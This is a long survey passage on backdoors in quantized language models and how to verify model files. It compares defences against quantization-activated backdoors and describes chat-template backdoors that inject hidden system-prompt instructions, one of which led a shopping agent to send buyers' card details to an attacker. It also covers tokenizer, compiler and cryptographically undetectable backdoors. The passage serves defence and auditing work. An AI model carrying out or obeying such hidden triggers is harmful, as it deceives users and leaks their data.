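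Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, proposed a more deliberate change. Their method, QVec, measures how far quantization moves each weight, then moves the original weight some fraction of that distance in the opposite direction and quantizes it again:

W′ = W − α(Q − W)

Here Q means the restored weights, and α sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.3 and the original step, the tiny model's second weight moves from -0.15 to about -0.155. Its code changes from -3 to -4, and the third code changes from 2 to 1. The quantized result is now -0.089, so the model refuses.

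QVec also changes many harmless codes. With evenly spaced codes and a fixed step, α = 0.3 moves every weight that lies more than 0.385 steps from its code across the boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, this affects about 23% of them, and each ends up further from its original value than it would with ordinary rounding. The method can lower a model's general ability, as these larger errors would suggest. In one test on Gemma-2B in NF4, it reduced mentions of McDonald's from 89.3% to 0.07% but also lowered the MMLU score from 38.9% to 31.9%.

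Other methods choose the rounding direction more carefully. EFRAP, a defence for image classifiers, sometimes rounds a weight away from the nearest code to keep each layer's output close to the original. Yang and colleagues tested it at 4 bits on Tiny-ImageNet. With ResNet-18, EFRAP cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 2% and lowered accuracy by about two points. With MobileNetV2, the attack still succeeded 39% of the time, and accuracy fell from 33% to 20%. QVec worked much better on MobileNetV2, but the researchers found no acceptable setting for ResNet-18 under their stricter accuracy limit.

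QuantGuard, designed for language models, learns the rounding directions by training on harmless examples. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared it with noise, QVec and their own method, also called ReQOR, which leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a correction to each layer. To calculate the corrections, ReQOR runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and finds the main ways quantization has changed each layer's output.

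| Defence | Jailbreak success, Qwen2.5-3B | Change in MMLU, in points | Success of the outlier attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 88.2% | – | 68.2% |
| Noise | 0.2% | -0.5 | 58.7% |
| QVec | 0.0% | -5.6 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | +0.4 | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.0% | +3.0 | 0.3% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 2.4% | +1.7 | 6.9% |

The jailbreak column averages three formats under one of the older types of attack. The MMLU column averages all the older attacks on the same model and compares each defence with undefended quantization. The last column averages eight cases in which the attack from *Widening the Gap* had succeeded.

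All the defences stopped the older attack, but only ReQOR stopped the newer one. Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard failed because it can only choose between nearby codes, while outliers distort the spacing between the codes. ReQOR's full correction increases the models' average size from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, but its small correction increases it to only 2.90 GiB.

These results may be too favourable to ReQOR. The attackers had not designed their models to defeat it, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge not testing an attack that stays inconspicuous on harmless inputs. They also tested only backdoors with no trigger besides quantization. A correction based on 50 ordinary prompts might not remove behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase.

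### A repaired file no longer matches

Noise, QVec, EFRAP and QuantGuard all change the codes, so the repaired file differs from W's standard conversion, as Liu and Tsai point out for EFRAP and QuantGuard. The defender may have removed a backdoor, but users can no longer use an ordinary rebuild to confirm that nobody added another.

A dishonest publisher could take advantage of this, because QURA, the attack that plants a trigger through rounding choices, also moves weights away from their nearest codes. If users get used to hearing that a file differs because somebody made it safer, the publisher can give the same explanation.

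One solution is to treat the repair as part of the recipe, with the publisher releasing the repair program and its settings so that a verifier can repeat the whole process. This should be fairly easy for QVec, whose correction is simple arithmetic once α is known. For noise, the verifier would also need the random seed. The publisher should choose the seed after the supplier has signed W, since an attacker who knew the noise in advance could compensate for it. QuantGuard would be much harder to reproduce, because it involves training and has the same problems as other learned rounding methods.

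ReQOR leaves Q unchanged, so a verifier can still compare Q with the standard conversion and check the correction separately. Its inventors don't discuss this advantage. But calculating the correction requires running the model, so different hardware may give slightly different results, as with an importance matrix. The correction also changes the model's behaviour by design, and a malicious correction could add a new backdoor.

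### What can an audit of weights establish?

A mathematical guarantee would be more convincing than tests or repairs. Evans and Tanner proved that a classifier's answer to a given input cannot change if the total change to its weights is small enough. The limit depends on how confident the classifier is and how sensitive its output is to its weights. For one image and a classifier with a backdoor activated by pruning, they calculated that removing up to 10% of the weights would not change the answer, and in practice it changed at 17%.

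This result is useful for a known input, but the guarantee for one image doesn't extend to the same image with a white square added.

Cryptography suggests that some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, even without quantization. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes a model with a hidden check for a digital signature. When the attacker encodes a valid signature in small changes to an input, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. A tester who lacks the private key and can only send inputs and read the answers cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor without breaking the signature scheme.

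An auditor who could examine the weights might notice the signature check. The paper gives another construction that hides the backdoor even from that auditor, for a simple kind of model that relies on randomly chosen features. The attacker draws the random numbers from a specially prepared distribution, and under a cryptographic assumption no efficient test can tell the resulting model from one built honestly.

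If the assumption holds, no efficient audit can find every possible backdoor in every kind of model. This does not prove that today's language models can hide backdoors from every inspection. The construction that resists inspection of the weights covers much simpler models, and a real attacker may leave traces.

Researchers have had some success finding less carefully hidden triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks for fragments that cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and output. It recovered working triggers from a range of models without being given the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

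A scanner of this kind should examine Q as well as W, since retraining may have removed the full-precision model's response to the trigger. But the scanner may work less well on Q. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that quantization can weaken the signals backdoor detectors rely on while leaving the backdoor intact.

Quantization on its own is a much easier trigger to look for than a secret phrase. The popular formats are public and fairly few, so an auditor can test the model in each of them, but nobody can try every phrase. An audit that includes the quantized files people run can therefore rule out the kind of attack demonstrated on language models so far, at least for the behaviours it tests. If the attacker has also added a secret phrase, the auditor can report only which formats and detection methods they used and that they found nothing.

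## What must a check cover besides the weights, and whom must its users trust?

Thompson put his backdoor in a compiler, but he pointed out that he could have used any program that handles other programs. He expected such backdoors to be harder to find the closer the program was to the hardware.

Rebuilding a quantized model tests only one program, the quantizer. Other programs format the conversation, split the text into tokens, load the weights and do the arithmetic. Any of these programs, or the processor that runs them, could change the model's replies even if every weight matches the rebuild.

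### Chat templates and tokenizers

The chat template is a small program that runs before every reply and lays out the conversation for the model. It marks which words come from the user and which belong to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. Models generally treat the system prompt as authoritative.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that a publisher can hide a backdoor in a model's chat template without changing the weights. They added fewer than ten lines to each template. If the latest message contained a trigger phrase, the modified template put a hidden instruction into the system prompt. Otherwise its output was identical to the original template's.

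They tested 18 models in four programs that run language models. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, they measured no change. The attack was less reliable on agents. In one benchmark, it succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models but 19% with a third.

The trigger can also be ordinary text. In another test, an agent bought two items from a mock online store, and the template's trigger was the wording of the checkout form. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attacker, then completed the purchase normally.

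In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on nine models, with success rates of up to 100%. Both groups found that Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag their files. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, but these templates contain only ordinary text and conditions. A language model that Wang and colleagues used to judge the templates caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

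Templates are much easier to compare than weights because they aren't rounded. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it with the developer's, line by line. They doubt that this would work for a whole platform, because organisations often change templates for good reasons and the tool would flag every change.

The objection is weaker when the aim is to match an audited release. The auditors tested the original template, so users should know about any change to it, and a reviewer can read the changed lines. Reviewers also have few templates to read. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. An attacker can encode the trigger phrase to get past an automatic scanner, but a human reviewer would have good reason to suspect encoded text in a formatting program.

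The check must also compare the two releases' tokenizers exactly. A tokenizer gives each unit of text a number, and if somebody swapped the numbers for "safe" and "unsafe", the model would process each word as the other.

A verifier has to take both parts from the developer's checkpoint. When Liu and Tsai rebuilt quantized models, they copied these parts from the publisher's file, so they would also have copied any tampering.

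### The software that runs the model

A flaw in llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, once allowed a malicious template to run any code on the user's computer. Developers can prevent this by restricting what templates may do, but Fogel and colleagues note that these restrictions don't stop a template from adding a sentence to the prompt.

Deep-learning compilers, which translate a model's calculations into instructions for a particular processor, are open to an attack closer to Thompson's. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a hidden check for a trigger to the models it compiled. The models' weights and their results on ordinary inputs stayed the same, and the trigger worked every time. The text trigger never occurred in Wikipedia. A tester who knew the scheme could have tried all of the roughly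 five million possible text triggers of that kind, but the image trigger had 2^300 possibilities.

A tester can adapt diverse double-compiling to check for a corrupt TVM executable by building TVM from its source with an unrelated compiler, compiling the model again with that build, and comparing the two compiled models. This works only if TVM's output is repeatable. The test won't catch malicious code in TVM's public source, which somebody has to find by reading.

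Clifford and colleagues considered another use of diversity, compiling each layer of the model with a different compiler. They advised against it because an attacker could corrupt any of the added compilers, and one corrupt compiler might be enough. Wheeler's method doesn't have this weakness because it compares the results of different tools instead of combining them in one product.

An untampered compiler can also activate a backdoor, as an untampered quantizer can. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) exploited the fact that compiled models do their arithmetic in a slightly different order. In their preliminary tests, this changed the outputs by less than a millionth and altered no decisions. They then built six models that magnified such differences. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After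 compilation with unmodified commercial compilers, the trigger worked every time.

The same researchers examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found inputs that the compiled model classified differently from the original. They call these inputs "natural triggers", but they found them by looking for near-ties between a model's top two answers, so the triggers are not evidence that anybody planted a backdoor.

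Although neither group attacked llama.cpp, their results are a reason for auditors to test a quantized file in the software people will use to run it. That software is an ordinary program, so its developers can make its builds reproducible in the usual way.

### Memory and processors

A model file can have the right hash even if the weights in memory have been changed, because the hash covers only the stored copy. Clifford and colleagues cite an attack in which someone with some control over the operating system changed the weights of a running model.

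A corrupt processor could do the same even if all the software were sound, for instance by multiplying incorrectly when a trigger appeared. Verifiers can protect their own rebuilds by using several types of hardware, but they can't vouch for the user's computer. People who run a model at home already trust that computer with their passwords and messages, so they don't have to trust a new party to run the model on it.

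### A public log of rebuilds

Few users will rebuild a model themselves, so they need a way to rely on people who do. Liu and Tsai propose the following arrangement:

1. The developers of llama.cpp switch off contraction by default when they compile the quantizer, so that honest conversions on different machines agree.
2. The publisher of Q signs a manifest, a list of everything that went into the conversion. It contains the hash of W, the format of each tensor, the hash of the exact importance matrix, the quantizer's version and compiler setting, and the non-weight parts.
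3. Independent rebuilders obtain those inputs, repeat the conversion and compare hashes.
4. Each rebuilder signs a report of a match or mismatch and adds it to a public log. The log is append-only, so nobody can quietly remove a report.
5. Users look up the results instead of repeating the work.

Most of the components already exist. A system called in-toto provides signed manifests, Sigstore runs a public log for software signatures, and ggufpacker repeats conversions exactly on different machines. The proposal adds a precise list of what the manifest must contain for GGUF.

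The arrangement depends on each party in a different way:

| Party | What it must do | What happens if it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | release and sign a harmless W | the rebuild matches, and Q may be harmful |
| Publisher of Q | list the true inputs and make them available | an edited Q fails to match, but a harmful importance matrix does not |
| Rebuilders | run the conversion and report the true result | one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an edit |
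| Log operator | keep every report and show everyone the same log | users may never see a mismatch |
| User | hash the downloaded file and read the reports | a user who skips this has no protection |

Liu and Tsai assume that at least one rebuilder is honest, that nobody can forge the developer's signature or find two files with the same hash, and that the signed weights are trustworthy. They treat the log as a standard component and do not list its operator's honesty as an assumption. But an operator who showed some users an edited copy could hide the only honest report from them. Rebuilders can guard against this by comparing their copies of the log.

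If at least one rebuilder is honest, somebody will detect the tampering, but a user who reads only a dishonest rebuilder's report, or none at all, will still run the file. The most reliable solution is probably for download tools such as Ollama to check the log automatically. They would need one rule for files with no reports and another for files with conflicting reports. A tool could hold back a disputed file until someone else had repeated the conversion. A dishonest rebuilder could then delay a legitimate release with a false report, but only briefly.

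The tool must also hash the file the user received, because a dishonest publisher could give the rebuilders a clean file and send one particular user a different one.

### What current standards record

The manifest would spread faster if an existing standard required it. The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing is the most direct successor to ordinary software signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signer's manifest lists the path and hash of every file in a model's repository. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

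*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each reply. It is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and has not adopted the proposal. CycloneDX's ML-BOM is an inventory of a model's components and datasets. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a general specification for protecting software builds and recording how they happened.

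| Standard | Latest version | What it records | What a rebuilder may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | software library 1.1.1, October 2025 | hashes of all released files | a link from Q to W, and the build environment |
| Sharif's draft | revision 01, August 2026 | hashes of W, Q and the quantizer, and rounding errors per layer | the importance matrix, and the compiler and its settings |
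| CycloneDX ML-BOM | part of the ECMA-424 standard | the model's components and datasets | the importance matrix and build environment |
| SLSA provenance | 1.2, November 2025 | the output, the build service, its parameters and known dependencies | anything the service leaves out of the optional fields |

With OpenSSF Model Signing, a publisher can sign a repository that contains the quantized model, its template and an importance matrix, so that users can detect later changes to any of them. But Liu and Tsai point out that the signature doesn't link the matrix to the model made with it. OpenSSF (2025) left richer metadata, such as details of the training data and hardware, for later. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) describes a broader effort to trace datasets and agent workflows as well as models. The signing software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labelled "alpha".

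Sharif's draft comes closest to describing a quantization, because it links Q to W and identifies the quantizer by name and hash. The hash would let someone confirm that they have the same executable. But as Liu and Tsai note, a verifier with a different type of computer can't learn from the hash how to build an equivalent one.

The draft also recommends rejecting a quantized model if the rounding error in any layer is too large. This should catch crude tampering but not small targeted edits. It should also miss quantization-activated attacks, which the draft lists as a threat with a success rate of 88.7%, because an honest conversion of a model prepared for such an attack has only ordinary rounding errors.

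SLSA's format has room for everything in the manifest, but publishers don't have to supply all of it. At Build Level 3, a build service must record every setting that an outsider can control. Recording its own internal settings, which could include the compiler setting for contraction, is optional. The service only has to make a best effort to list dependencies, and that list is the natural place for an importance matrix. Liu and Tsai therefore suggest extra rules for quantization that would make these entries compulsory.

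That would fit the way the standard has grown. SLSA (2025) added requirements for source code in version 1.2 and announced that work on build environments and dependencies continued. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* also recognises "verified reproducible" builds, in which two or more independent build services confirm each other's results. Liu and Tsai's rebuilders would confirm each other's results for quantized models in the same way.

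### Attestation by secure hardware

Rebuilding doesn't work if honest conversions give different results or if outsiders can't obtain W. Attestation avoids both problems. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to alter. The hardware hashes the program and signs a statement that the program produced a particular output from particular inputs. Liu and Tsai point to *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025), which uses this kind of hardware to compile verifiable software on untrusted machines.

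For a quantized model, the statement would contain the hashes of the quantizer, W, the other inputs and Q. A user would check the hardware's signature, compare the hash of W with the one the developer signed, and compare the hash of Q with that of the downloaded file. The user would also need to know that the quantizer's hash belongs to an approved version.

Liu and Tsai stress that such a statement shows which quantizer ran, not that it is correct. If a corrupt compiler had built the approved executable, the hardware would still certify its corrupt output. Reviewers would therefore have to read the quantizer's source and check, with a reproducible build or diverse double-compiling, that the executable corresponds to it. They would need to do this only once per version, however many models it converts.

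Attestation and rebuilding require trust in different parties. With attestation, every user depends on the hardware maker and on the protected area having no flaw that lets the owner interfere. Anyone who extracts a signing key from the hardware can forge statements for files it never produced. With a rebuild, users need one honest rebuilder and a way to see its report, and anyone who doubts the report can repeat the work on another company's processor.

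After the first run, attestation takes less work than rebuilding, because each user only has to check a signature, while every rebuilder must download the weights and convert them. But the publisher must run the conversion on suitable hardware. Nobody can attest a conversion that has already happened, so the publisher would have to remake the files now in circulation. Users can check an old file by rebuilding it, even years later, if the inputs still exist.

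Attestation has a clear advantage when W is not public, because a developer can keep the full-precision weights private and let outsiders check only their hash. Attestation also suits GPTQ, AWQ and learned rounding, where different hardware may never produce the same bits. For ordinary GGUF files with public weights, rebuilding seems better because it doesn't depend on the security of one company's hardware. Liu and Tsai also prefer rebuilding wherever it works.

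Attestation can also cover some of the software that runs a model. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes a signed receipt that links the model's identity to the hashes of a request and its reply. This could help people who use a model on someone else's server and can't inspect the template or the program. The draft describes the receipt as evidence rather than a verdict, because somebody still has to decide whether to trust the hardware and program it names.

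### Files made by the original developer

The simplest alternative is for the developer to make the quantized files, have auditors test them, and then sign them. Users need only the developer's public key and a program that checks signatures, not a log, a manifest or special hardware. If the signature covers the whole GGUF file, it protects the template and tokenizer too.

This has the largest benefit for the least effort, because users of W already have to trust its developer. NVIDIA's catalogue shows that a large company can sign everything it publishes. The auditors can test the exact files people will run, including for backdoors that quantization activates.

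The signature still doesn't guarantee that the developer's conversion machine or, as Clifford and colleagues observe, the rest of the signer's supply chain is trustworthy. If the developer also published the importance matrix and the build environment, outsiders could check the conversion by rebuilding the quantized model.

Developers also can't supply every file people want. Volunteers try formats a model's developer doesn't offer, and quantize fine-tuned versions the developer has never seen. Developers could sensibly sign and audit a few popular formats, and leave rebuilders to check the rest.
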